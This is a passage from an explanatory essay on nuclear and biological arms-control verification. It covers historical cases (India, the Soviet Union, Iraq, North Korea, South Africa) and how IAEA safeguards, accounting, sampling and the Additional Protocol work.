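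Suppliers then wrote the same rule into their terms of sale. Canada, France, Japan, West Germany, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union began meeting in 1975 in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group's own history, *Why was the NSG created?*, traces it to the Indian explosion, which had shown that buyers could misuse technology supplied for peaceful purposes. The group's guidelines, which the IAEA published in 1978 as *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export*, require a formal assurance from the buyer's government that explicitly excludes any nuclear explosive, so that the buyer cannot later interpret the condition to allow one. They also require IAEA safeguards on a list of sensitive items.

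Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, had approved the plan after admitting to his Canadian counterpart that American safeguards had also been "lousy", according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). France, which had also refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, worried that poorer countries would see the group as a cartel and joined only on condition that its members act by consensus. The guidelines were voluntary. An American official who helped found the group thought they closed many loopholes but could not stop a country from developing the technology itself.

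The test also changed what suppliers asked of other countries. In 1969, President Richard Nixon had ordered that the United States not press any country to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *The smiling Buddha effect* (O'Mahoney, 2020) uses diplomatic records to argue that India's test reversed this policy. Canada applied pressure more bluntly than the United States, making uranium for Italy and reactors for South Korea conditional on ratifying the treaty. Both countries ratified it. Pressure was less effective on India itself, because when Canada cut off fuel and equipment as a penalty, the Soviet Union replaced it as a supplier.

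### The Soviet Union's biological weapons

The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention, signed it in 1972, and became one of its three depositaries, the governments that keep the official text and register new members. In 1975 it told a disarmament conference in Geneva that it had none of the banned weapons. The convention prohibits making or keeping biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. A laboratory that develops vaccines can therefore be lawful even if it has much the same equipment as an unlawful one.

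Other members had almost no way to check. Britain's original draft had provided for on-site verification and a ban on research. The United States and the Soviet Union removed both in the final negotiations, according to CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland. A member that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Much of the secret programme operated under Biopreparat, an organisation that officially belonged to the civilian pharmaceutical industry and did produce some medicines. The clearest outward sign that something was wrong came in 1979, when at least 64 people died in an outbreak of disease in the city of Sverdlovsk. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected an accident at a military laboratory in the city, and from 1984 the Reagan administration publicly accused Moscow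 of breaking the convention. But Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised the American government on biological weapons, discussed the outbreak with Soviet doctors in Moscow in 1986 and found their explanation plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team to Sverdlovsk that mapped where the victims had been and showed in 1994 that most were in a narrow zone downwind of the military compound.

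Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described a programme much larger than Western governments had thought. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992 and gave a similar account. Estimates of the workforce run as high as 65,000 people at dozens of sites. Defectors can exaggerate to please their hosts, and other specialists have disputed some of Alibekov's later claims. But he and Pasechnik gave their accounts to different governments and agreed on the main point, which President Boris Yeltsin then confirmed.

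Senior Soviet officials oversaw this work. A CISSM (2013) presentation on the programme's history lists among its overseers a directorate of the Soviet General Staff and the Military Industrial Commission, which supervised every Soviet weapon from the building of the factory onwards. Under Mikhail Gorbachev, the party's secretary for the defence industry was involved too. The leadership had intensified the work in January 1973, nine months after signing the treaty. Soviet leaders may also have misjudged the United States, which had publicly given up biological weapons in 1969. American double agents had been passing false information to Moscow about secret weapons research, and some historians think this persuaded Soviet officials that the renunciation was a lie.

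In early 1992 Yeltsin told President George H. W. Bush that the programme had existed. That May he said in a newspaper interview that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths. Russia also declared to the United Nations that its offensive work had continued until March 1992. In September Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on a "trilateral process" of visits to one another's sites. British and American experts, who had already visited four Soviet institutes in 1991, saw more of the former Biopreparat network in 1993 and 1994. Times Higher Education's *Will plague and pox be the weapons of choice in future?* describes these visits as secret and says that the experts found evidence of very large production capacity.

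Russian teams made return visits to Britain and the United States, including to pharmaceutical companies' plants. But the three governments could not agree on rules for visits to military laboratories, and the process had lapsed by about 1996 without Western experts ever entering Russia's. Russia later withdrew the admission, and its official position became that the Soviet Union had had no offensive programme, according to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* still describes considerable uncertainty about how much of the old capability Russia has dismantled.

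The mistake in this case was to infer that a government that had helped write a ban would probably obey it. The Soviet Union risked very little by signing, because the treaty gave nobody the right to inspect. Western governments had concluded that biological weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, which may also have misled their officials by making it easy to assume that Moscow had concluded the same.

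### Iraq's two nuclear programmes before 1991

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and declared a modest research programme at Tuwaitha, a nuclear centre near Baghdad. In 1981 Israel bombed a French-built reactor there before it started running. Iraq protested that the reactor was for peaceful research and under safeguards, and the UN Security Council condemned the attack.

IAEA inspectors kept visiting Tuwaitha, usually twice a year, and confirmed that the uranium fuel for the remaining research reactors was still there. Iraq's safeguards agreement limited routine inspections to agreed points where it had declared nuclear material, so inspectors did not enter other buildings on the site, where Iraqi scientists were experimenting with enrichment. The IAEA could in theory demand a "special inspection" elsewhere, but it had never used this power to search for a hidden plant and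 had little information about where to look.

After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council required the defeated Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and gave inspectors access to any site. In June, inspectors who were refused entry to one base photographed trucks leaving it with large pieces of enrichment equipment, and Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. In July, Iraq admitted to a large enrichment programme. Its biggest effort used electromagnets to enrich uranium, a method the United States had developed in the 1940s and then given up as inefficient. American intelligence had missed most of the programme. According to the US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the war began, and inspectors later found more than twenty.

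Iraq also planned to make a bomb from its declared reactor fuel. It disclosed this in 1995, after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq had begun a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from the safeguarded fuel for a single bomb. IAEA inspectors counted the fuel that November and correctly found all of it in place, but Iraq was already preparing to divert it.

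It was therefore a mistake to infer from "Iraq has not diverted its declared material" that Iraq had no weapons programme. A state enriching uranium in a secret building will pass an inspection of its declared fuel as easily as an innocent state. Carlson notes that, before Iran, parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty that cheated mostly did so through secret programmes with little or no link to their declared ones. Mark Hibbs, in an essay in Squassoni (2021), *The Next Fifty Years of Nuclear Proliferation*, points out that the IAEA has never concluded that a state diverted plutonium for a bomb from a safeguarded power reactor. That is reassuring about power reactors, but it may also mean that governments seeking weapons avoid sites that inspectors regularly visit.

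The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme led to the Additional Protocol, which gave IAEA inspectors wider access. Iraq had also bought much of its equipment openly, by telling foreign companies that it was for ordinary industry. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which had not met since 1978, started meeting again. In 1992 it responded to these purchases by adding guidelines on dual-use exports, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

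### Iraq's missing weapons in 2002 and 2003

In December 2002 Iraq gave the United Nations a declaration of about 12,000 pages and said that it had no nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. This central claim was true, but several governments did not believe it. Two months earlier, American intelligence agencies had said with high confidence in a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most of them also thought that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau, which had warned in 1972 that India could hide a nuclear test, disagreed about the nuclear programme.

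Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 after almost four years away. By the time they left in March 2003, a UN commission led by Hans Blix had carried out more than 700 inspections at about 400 sites. It found a small number of empty chemical warheads, which Iraq should have declared, and missiles that could fly further than the permitted 150 kilometres. Iraq began to destroy the missiles under supervision. The commission found no chemical or biological weapons. On 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that three months of inspections had produced "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear weapons programme. His inspectors had concluded that Iraq's aluminium tubes were probably for rockets, not for centrifuges as the Americans believed, and that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries.

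Blix was more critical of Iraq than ElBaradei. In January he had said that Iraq did not seem to have genuinely accepted disarmament. His main complaint was that Iraq's accounting was incomplete. One Iraqi document, for example, suggested that about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for. But he warned the Security Council not to "jump to the conclusion that they exist", though he said they might. On 7 March he said that resolving the remaining questions would take months. The United States and its allies invaded thirteen days later.

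Iraq's history made its denials hard to believe. In the summer of 1991 it secretly destroyed many of the weapons it had hidden from inspectors. This violated the UN resolution, which required inspectors to supervise the destruction, and left Iraq with few records to prove what it had done. Until 1995 it also denied having had an offensive biological programme. When Iraqi officials said in 2002 that the weapons were gone, they were repeating a claim they had made earlier when it was false. In a 2006 retrospective, later declassified, the CIA concluded that its analysts had read each late Iraqi disclosure as further proof of deception and had not seriously considered that Iraq might be making a clumsy attempt to tell the truth.

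Iraq had earned a reputation for concealment in the 1990s, so it got very little credit for a clean inspection in 2003. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an official is 90 per cent sure Iraq has hidden weapons, and expects inspectors to find them nine times out of ten if they exist. A search that finds nothing should cut that confidence to about 47 per cent. But if the official thinks Iraq hides weapons so well that inspectors would find them only one time in ten, the same search should cut it only to 89 per cent.

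Saddam may also have wanted Iran to stay unsure whether Iraq had disarmed. After his capture he told an FBI interrogator that he had feared letting Iran see how weak Iraq was. The Iraq Survey Group, a team of mainly American, British and Australian experts, searched for weapons after the invasion and also thought he had used ambiguity to deter Iran. A government in that position has to convince one audience that it has disarmed while keeping another in doubt, and Iraq did neither very well.

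The Iraq Survey Group's final report, which its head Charles Duelfer delivered in September 2004, dealt with Iraq's stockpiles and Saddam Hussein's intent separately. The group judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. It found only a small number of old, abandoned chemical munitions and no direct evidence of plans for a new biological weapons programme after 1996. But it concluded that Saddam wanted to recreate his weapons capability once UN sanctions had ended and the economy had recovered.

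The evidence about intent was weaker. The group found no written plan for reviving the weapons and no department responsible for planning it. It relied heavily on interviews with Saddam's subordinates, many of them prisoners, who said they had understood his wishes from long acquaintance and occasional remarks. They may well have been right, but Saddam's plan depended on sanctions ending, which might never have happened, and on what he would decide then.

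American analysts were roughly right about what Saddam wanted but badly wrong about which weapons he had. They reasoned that a ruler who had used chemical weapons, hidden others and obstructed inspectors would have kept some. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in 2005 that analysts had in effect reversed the burden of proof by looking for evidence that Iraq had disarmed and keeping their original belief when they found none. Their beliefs about mobile biological laboratories were based largely on the false story of one Iraqi defector in Germany. After defecting in 1995, Kamel told UN inspectors that he had ordered the destruction of all Iraq's chemical weapons. Officials often cited his defection as proof that Iraq lied, but tended to omit that statement.

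### What the four cases have in common

In three of the cases, governments believed a peaceful claim or failed to check it. In the fourth, Iraq in 2003, they treated hostile intent as proof of capability. Officials had a fair idea of what Saddam wanted but guessed wrongly about what he could do. They made the opposite mistake with India in 1974, when they knew what the country could do but guessed wrongly about what it had decided. In both cases, they used evidence about either intent or capability to fill a gap in their knowledge of the other.

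Political leaders' priorities influenced both mistakes. Nixon and Kissinger cared little about nuclear proliferation before 1974, and intelligence officers did not look very hard at India. In 2002 the White House cared a great deal about Iraq. The National Security Archive draws this contrast and notes that, according to some critics, the White House pressured analysts into picking out the reports that supported the case against Saddam. The official American inquiries found no evidence that anyone had forced analysts to change their conclusions. But knowing which answer the president expects can lead analysts to examine the opposite answer less carefully, even without an order.

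One error can also help to cause the next. American agencies had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991, and their successors in 2002 were determined not to do so again. More suspicion catches more cheats but also produces more false accusations. If ten of 100 states were secretly seeking weapons, and inspectors caught 40 per cent of those ten and wrongly accused 2 per cent of the other 90, they would catch four, miss six and accuse about two innocent states. If governments then accepted much weaker evidence, they might catch eight of the ten but also accuse 20 per cent of the innocent states, or 18. Inspectors with access to more buildings could catch the same eight without the extra false accusations.

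These cases cannot show how often governments misjudge a programme, because they are famous for having gone wrong. Even so, some people were close to the truth. The Japanese diplomat named the right desert, the Reagan administration was right to accuse Moscow, and the inspectors in Iraq in 2003 reported no weapons because there were no stockpiles. Governments had the inspectors' first-hand reports before the invasion, but several gave more weight to what they already believed about Saddam.

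## How do nuclear inspectors check a country's declaration?

IAEA inspectors visit a nuclear plant to check the written account the state has already given them of what is inside. They work under a standard agreement that the agency's governing board negotiated in the early 1970s for Non-Proliferation Treaty members that don't have nuclear weapons. Earlier safeguards relied on inspections, samples and measurements. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) note in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* that the new agreement added explicit provisions for seals and cameras.

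Under this agreement, inspectors have to find out whether material has gone missing, not what the government intends. The objective is the timely detection of any diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material to explosives "or for purposes unknown". Because of that last phrase, if 20 kg of plutonium is missing, the agency does not have to prove that someone plans to build a bomb with it, which would be very difficult. The governing board can report a state to the UN Security Council solely because the agency is unable to verify that no diversion has taken place.

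The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material at which it cannot rule out that a bomb could be made. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. For detection to be timely, the agency aims to discover a diversion of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month. It allows about a year for low-enriched uranium, which needs more work before it can be used in a bomb.

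### The declaration and the first visits

Once the agreement is in force, a state sends the IAEA an initial report listing all its nuclear material, along with design information for each plant. It then reports every change, such as a fuel delivery. Operators divide each plant into accounting areas, with measurement points for everything that enters or leaves an area.

Inspectors compare the state's reports with the operator's records, then check those records against the material. They also walk through the building with the drawings, looking for anything the drawings don't show, such as an extra pipe between two tanks. A state normally gets at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at a plant with plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and a week's notice elsewhere, although some inspections are unannounced.

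A declaration must be both correct, meaning that what the state declared is true, and complete, meaning that the state declared everything it should have. A plant's records can help inspectors check correctness, but they are little use for finding a second, undeclared plant.

Inspectors have nothing to check if a country makes no declaration. Some states with little or no nuclear material still have an early version of a simplified protocol that suspends the requirement to submit an initial report and the IAEA's right to carry out verification. The agency's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reported that 13 states were in this position in June 2025 and that the agency no longer draws any conclusion about them. Nobody suspects most of these countries of anything, but the agency has no evidence either way.

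### Why the books never quite balance

Fuel for a power reactor comes in assemblies with serial numbers, so inspectors can check it largely by counting. A reprocessing plant is much harder to check because it dissolves spent fuel in acid to extract the plutonium, which then moves through tanks and pipes as a liquid before it becomes a powder. Operators have to estimate the amount of plutonium from volumes, weights and laboratory samples, and each of these measurements has some error.

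For each accounting period, inspectors work out

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg in spent fuel, ships 7,900 kg and ends the year with 360 kg. The material unaccounted for is 40 kg, enough for five bombs at the IAEA's figure of 8 kg each. But an honest operator could easily get this result. If the measurements have a typical error (one standard deviation) of 1 per cent of throughput, that error is 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. The quantities are realistic, since Japan designed its reprocessing plant at Rokkasho to separate about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year.

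Inspectors therefore have to decide how large a gap should trigger an alarm. If they accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, and errors follow the usual bell curve, the threshold is about 1.65 times the error, or 132 kg. A true loss of 132 kg would trigger the alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to make the loss look smaller as larger. For inspectors to be 95 per cent sure of an alarm, the loss must exceed the threshold by another 1.65 times the error, for a total of about 3.3 times the error, or 264 kg.

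| Plutonium removed in a year | Significant quantities | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 26% |
| 132 kg | 16.5 | 50% |
| 264 kg | 33 | 95% |

Under these assumptions, annual accounting can hardly distinguish a plant that has lost one bomb's worth of plutonium from a plant that has lost none.

Calculating the material balance every month helps inspectors detect smaller losses. The plant handles about 667 kg a month, so a 1 per cent error is 6.7 kg, and inspectors could detect a loss of about 22 kg within the month with the same confidence. That is still nearly three significant quantities, and the calculation assumes that the operator takes it all in one month. An operator who removed 2 kg a month would have three bombs' worth after a year, while each monthly balance looked normal. Adding up the twelve balances might not reveal the loss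 either, because a badly calibrated instrument tends to be wrong in the same direction every time.

Critics have pointed to this weakness for decades. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded against Diversion* describes a 1990 paper by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (not the Miller who studied energy programmes), which concluded that the IAEA could not meet its own detection goals at large plutonium plants, for both political and technical reasons. The Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project's *IAEA Cannot Safeguard Nuclear Facilities against Theft, Diversion of Bomb-Grade Material* (2014) made much the same claim. That group was campaigning to stop the spread of enrichment and reprocessing, so it had a reason to stress the problem. Its claim would be hard to dispute if inspectors relied only on the accounts, but they also use cameras,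 seals and instruments that run unattended inside the plant. These make a large unnoticed removal much less likely than the table suggests, although cameras cannot measure how much plutonium is in a pipe.

Large gaps do occur. In January 2003 the Japanese government acknowledged that 206 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for at the Tokai reprocessing plant, which had operated for about 25 years. It later said that most of the missing plutonium had gone into waste or decayed. The IAEA did not accuse Japan of diversion. The explanation is plausible, but it relied on recalculating old estimates, and inspectors could not measure what had passed through the plant in 1980.

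### Seals, cameras and random samples

Measuring everything again at every visit would be slow and expensive, so inspectors try to make sure they can still rely on earlier measurements. They seal a container after checking it, and if the seal is intact a year later, they can assume that the contents are the same. For decades the usual seal was a small metal cap over the ends of a wire. Inspectors recorded the scratches inside each cap before using it, and staff in Vienna checked them against the record when the cap came back, to make sure that nobody had swapped it for a copy. A seal like this can't stop anyone from opening the container, but it makes it difficult to do so secretly.

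Cameras do a similar job in places where people need to keep working. A camera over a spent-fuel pool, for example, takes pictures often enough that nobody could bring in a heavy transport cask, load it and leave between two frames. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the agency had nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals in 2025. Its inspectors also made nearly 3,000 verification visits and took nearly 1,000 samples.

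Together these devices maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where monitored material is and what has happened to it. If a camera fails or a seal breaks, the record is interrupted and inspectors have to measure the material again. This may be difficult if, say, the operator has since sealed spent fuel inside a thick storage cask. The agency sometimes uses two independent systems, as it now does at a dry storage site in Brazil, so that one failure doesn't interrupt the record. Continuity of knowledge can also end for political reasons. In Iran, the loss of monitoring has left the agency unable to account for material it had once verified.

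Inspectors check only some of the items at most visits, and they choose them at random so that the operator cannot prepare the right ones. Suppose a store has 100 containers, the operator has emptied ten of them and replaced the contents with something that looks similar, and inspectors open 20. The chance that the first false container escapes the sample is 80 in 100. Given that it escapes, the chance that the next one does too is 79 in 99, and so on:

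80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × … × 71/91 ≈ 0.095

Inspectors would therefore find at least one false container about 90 per cent of the time, even though they would leave 80 containers unopened. If the operator had falsified only one container, the same sample would find it just 20 per cent of the time. So the number of containers inspectors need to open depends on how many the operator would have to falsify to obtain enough material for a bomb. If each held 1 kg of plutonium, the operator would have to falsify eight, and inspectors would have to open about 30 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the eight.

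The example also assumes that inspectors recognise a false container whenever they open one. If their instrument missed half of the false containers, opening 20 would reveal at least one of the ten only about two times in three. An operator might exploit this by removing a little material from every container, because a quick radiation measurement detects an empty container far more reliably than one that is 8 per cent short. Inspectors therefore use quick measurements on many items and careful ones on a few, and send small samples to the agency's laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, for chemical analysis.

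### How likely does detection have to be?

The standard agreement also gives deterrence as an aim, and deterrence doesn't require inspectors to catch every cheat. Let b be what a government would gain from undetected cheating, and c what it would lose if inspectors caught it, both compared with complying. If the probability of detection is p, cheating is worth on average

(1 − p)b − pc

Complying is worth zero on this scale, so cheating does not pay if the expression is below zero, which means that

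p > b/(b + c)

Inspectors need a better than even chance of detection if the gain and the loss are equal, just over 10 per cent if the loss is nine times the gain, and more than 90 per cent if the gain is nine times the loss. The sample of 20 containers gives about a 90.5 per cent chance of detection, so it would only just deter a government in the last case.

False alarms make deterrence harder. If governments punish an innocent state as harshly as a guilty one, and inspectors wrongly accuse it with probability a, then complying is worth −ac instead of zero, and the condition becomes p > (b + ac)/(b + c). When the gain and loss are equal, a 5 per cent false-alarm rate raises the required probability from 50 to 52.5 per cent. The effect is small here, but it grows if false accusations become common, because a government that expects punishment whatever it does has little reason to comply.

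The agency can influence p by opening more containers, but it has very little control over b or c. A government that fears invasion may value a bomb so highly that no realistic inspection would deter it, while another might give up the idea after a single difficult question from an inspector. The loss depends on how other governments respond, and detection has to come early enough for them to respond before the state has a weapon. So a state's intent affects whether inspections will deter it, even though inspectors can do their work without judging that intent.

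### North Korea's declaration of 1992

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. In its initial report that May, it declared about 90 grams of separated plutonium. It said it had separated the plutonium in a single operation in 1990, from damaged fuel rods from its small reactor at Yongbyon.

Inspectors in North Korea sampled the plutonium and the waste from separating it, and wiped laboratory surfaces for traces. Plutonium-241, one form of the metal, decays into americium at a known rate. Separation removes the americium, so the amount in a sample shows roughly when the plutonium was last separated. The samples indicated separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium that North Korea presented also differed in composition from the traces in the waste. Officials compared the mismatch to finding two gloves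 from different pairs, since it suggested that the plutonium matching the waste and the waste matching the plutonium were both missing.

The samples showed that the declaration was false, but not whether grams or kilograms of plutonium were missing. American satellite photographs pointed to two undeclared sites where North Korea seemed to have hidden waste that might have shown how much. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, calling them military sites, and announced in March that it was leaving the treaty. The IAEA's board found it in breach of its agreement and reported it to the Security Council in April. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, but the next year it unloaded the reactor's fuel without letting inspectors take the measurements that might have revealed the reactor's history.

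Inspectors could find this contradiction without judging what North Korea intended. The amounts involved were also tiny compared with the 206 kg at Tokai. A small sample that contradicts a government's account can be more alarming than a large gap that fits known measurement errors, because accounting errors cannot explain plutonium from a separation that supposedly never happened.

Detection did not solve the problem. In June 1994 the United States considered military strikes, and in October it agreed to arrange two new reactors and annual supplies of fuel oil in exchange for a freeze on North Korea's plutonium programme. That deal may well have been better than the alternatives, and it stopped plutonium production at Yongbyon for eight years. But a government estimating c, what it would lose by being caught, would have had reason to lower its estimate after the deal. North Korea left the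 treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

### South Africa's dismantled bombs

South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and declared a stock of highly enriched uranium without explaining why it had any. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told parliament that the country had built six nuclear bombs and had dismantled them before joining. Inspectors then had to check this claim about the past, because a government that had secretly kept one bomb could have made the same speech.

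Inspectors mainly compared the declared uranium with the amount that South Africa could have produced. They used daily operating records from its enrichment plant at Valindaba to work out how much uranium-235 had gone in and how much should have come out as product or waste. At first, the figures appeared not to match. After examining the records more closely and accounting for the waste, the agency judged that the declared stock was consistent with what the plant could have made. The team, which by then included nuclear-weapons experts, also interviewed former staff, visited the old weapons buildings and watched workers make two test shafts in the Kalahari Desert unusable.

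South Africa had destroyed many of its design documents, partly to keep them from spreading. This hindered inspectors less than it might have, because they mainly needed to trace the uranium, and those records survived. The government also let them visit any place connected with the programme, even where the standard agreement gave them no right to go. This cooperation was evidence that the government had no hidden bomb, since allowing such access would have been much riskier if it had one.

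In September 1993 the IAEA reported no sign that any sensitive part of South Africa's weapons programme remained in usable form. Its uranium accounting had a margin of error, as at any plant that handles uranium in bulk, and the agency did not conclude until around 2010 that all of the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use. Verification still went better than in Iraq, because South Africa could support its account with production records and people whom inspectors could question freely.

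### Looking for what a state did not declare

In May 1997, the IAEA's board responded to Iraq's hidden programme by approving the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that states can choose to accept.

A state with the Additional Protocol has to declare much more than nuclear material. It reports on uranium mines, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make centrifuge parts, and exports of specialised equipment. It must also describe every building on a nuclear site, including those it says are not used for nuclear work. This gives inspectors more chances to find a contradiction. If a factory has produced parts for 5,000 centrifuges and the only enrichment plant holds 3,000, inspectors will ask about the other 2,000.

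Inspectors can also visit more places, normally with 24 hours' notice and sometimes with two hours' notice if they are already on the site. They can take environmental samples, which may reveal tiny particles of enriched uranium long after the equipment has gone. The host may restrict what they see to protect commercial or military secrets, but it has to make reasonable efforts to resolve the inspectors' question some other way. The protocol does not give inspectors the right to enter whichever building they choose at any time.

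Wider access makes a clean result more informative. If better access raised the detection rate in the earlier example from 40 to 80 per cent, finding nothing would lower a 10 per cent suspicion to about 2.2 per cent instead of 6.4.

According to the IAEA, the Additional Protocol was in force in 144 states on 30 June 2025, and 138 of these also had the standard comprehensive agreement. Another 47 states, including Argentina, Brazil and Egypt, had safeguards agreements but no Additional Protocol in force. *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) noted that Guinea and Somalia brought protocols into force in 2026. That would bring the total to at least 146 if no state has left.

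Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that inspections under comprehensive agreements alone had repeatedly missed undeclared plants, especially before the 1990s, but found no known major failure where a state also had the Additional Protocol. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because very few states are known to have attempted a serious violation under the stronger system, and undetected violations would not appear in the record. States also choose whether to accept the protocol, so those planning to cheat may be more likely to stay out.

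Baker also points out that inspectors depend on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies to find many suspect sites. The Additional Protocol mainly changed the politics of visiting such sites. A special inspection under the older agreement amounted to an accusation, as it did in North Korea. A visit under the protocol can be fairly routine, so an inspector can ask to see a warehouse without starting a crisis.

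### The annual conclusion

A group of IAEA staff evaluates each state throughout the year. They compare its declarations with inspection results, laboratory analyses, satellite images, trade data and published research, and look for inconsistencies. For example, a state might report no reprocessing research while its scientists publish papers on dissolving spent fuel. Such a discrepancy often has an innocent explanation, so the IAEA usually asks the state about it next.

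The agency then draws a conclusion about each state. The "broader conclusion" is that all of a state's nuclear material, not only what it declared, remains in peaceful use. To reach it, the agency needs an Additional Protocol in force and no sign of diversion or of undeclared material or activities.

For 2025, the agency drew the broader conclusion for 75 states, according to *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian report by Elbalad News on the agency's annual statement. It drew the narrower conclusion for 63 states that had the Additional Protocol but were still under evaluation, and for 32 that had a comprehensive agreement but no Additional Protocol. It drew no conclusion for 11 states that still had the outdated simplified protocol, or for three members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that had not brought a comprehensive agreement into force.

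The agency bases its broader conclusion on checks of a country's nuclear material and activities for one year. A government that had secretly decided to seek a bomb in 2035, but had not yet acted on that decision, would receive the same conclusion as one with no such plan. When the United Arab Emirates received the conclusion for the fourth year running, its nuclear regulator said that this reflected the country's "unwavering commitment" to non-proliferation, according to Gulf News' *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?*. The country may well have such a commitment, but the agency's checks can't establish it.

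It also lets the agency use what it calls integrated safeguards, a combination of measures that often means fewer routine inspections for the state. Frequent checks of ordinary spent fuel are less urgent when the agency has a chance of finding a secret reprocessing plant. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded against Diversion* warns against pursuing this approach at the expense of better accounting in declared plants. The warning seems reasonable for large plutonium plants, where the accounts are weakest and the material needs the least further work.

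### The dispute over judging states as a whole

For a long time the IAEA planned inspections mainly by type of plant. It treated similar reactors similarly whatever country they were in, so Canada, Germany and Japan took up a large share of the effort because they had so many facilities. Under the state-level concept, which the agency developed after the Additional Protocol and set out in a 2013 report, staff consider a country's nuclear activities as a whole and plan inspections around the ways it could acquire material for a bomb.

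Russia led the objections from about 2012, and countries including Argentina, Brazil and Iran shared some of them. Critics worried that "state-specific factors" could be used to disguise political opinions. Staff in Vienna might inspect a country more heavily because powerful members disliked its government, or overlook problems in a friendly one. Critics also objected to the use of intelligence from other countries, which might be mistaken or invented, like the documents about Iraq and Niger that the IAEA exposed as forgeries in 2003. Some members added that the agency's staff had gone ahead with a major change before the member states had properly considered it.

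The agency replied in 2014 with a long supplement to its report. The supplement limited the state-specific factors to six, including the country's nuclear capabilities, the type of agreement it had, and its cooperation with inspectors, and described them as objective. It said staff would check the reliability of outside information and examine every technically plausible route to a bomb, without judging whether the state intended to take it. It also said the concept gave the agency no new legal rights. Member states have since accepted at least this explanation, and the IAEA's *Strengthening the effectiveness and improving the efficiency of Agency safeguards* (2024), a resolution of its annual conference, welcomed the clarifications.

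The agency has also tried to limit its staff's discretion. Under a procedure it finalised in 2024, staff estimate how long a state would need to complete each route to a bomb, and class the routes as near-term (two years or less), medium-term (two to five years) or long-term. A short route that uses separated plutonium or an enrichment plant gets more frequent and intensive checks than a long one that starts from natural uranium. To make the estimates comparable, outside experts helped define a model secret plant with standard processing times. Brazil and Russia, which had both criticised the concept, were among the countries that provided experts.

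The IAEA says this lets it "differentiate between States without discrimination". The claim is mostly convincing for planning inspections. A country with a large enrichment industry gets more attention however friendly its government is, and staff can explain the difference by pointing to its equipment. The changes have also been modest so far, because almost every state under the new procedure has had the same number of inspections as before or fewer.

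The critics' concern is more justified when staff evaluate their findings. Staff must decide which tips to follow up and whether a state's explanation of an odd result is good enough, and a standard processing time doesn't help with either decision. One of the six factors, cooperation, is also partly a matter of opinion, since a government that insists on its exact legal rights might look obstructive to one official and careful to another. By June 2025 the agency had applied the new procedure to 45 states, all of which already had the broader conclusion, and was still adapting it for the others, which will be a harder test.

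## Can purpose be inferred from the pattern of a programme?

William Foster told the US Senate in 1968 that the purpose of a nuclear activity could decide whether it was legal. He headed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which had negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty for the United States, and senators had asked him what the treaty meant by the "manufacture" of a nuclear weapon. He replied that facts showing that an activity's purpose was to acquire a nuclear explosive "would tend to show noncompliance" (Ford 2010, *Dumbing-Down Iranian Compliance Analysis*).

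Foster gave examples in extended remarks reprinted in an appendix to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2011). Building a prototype would count as manufacture, as would making parts useful only for a nuclear explosive. Enriching uranium for a peaceful programme under safeguards would not. But he added that safeguards alone would not settle whether an activity complied. On this reading, if two identical enrichment plants were both open to inspectors, one could be legal and the other illegal because their owners had different purposes.

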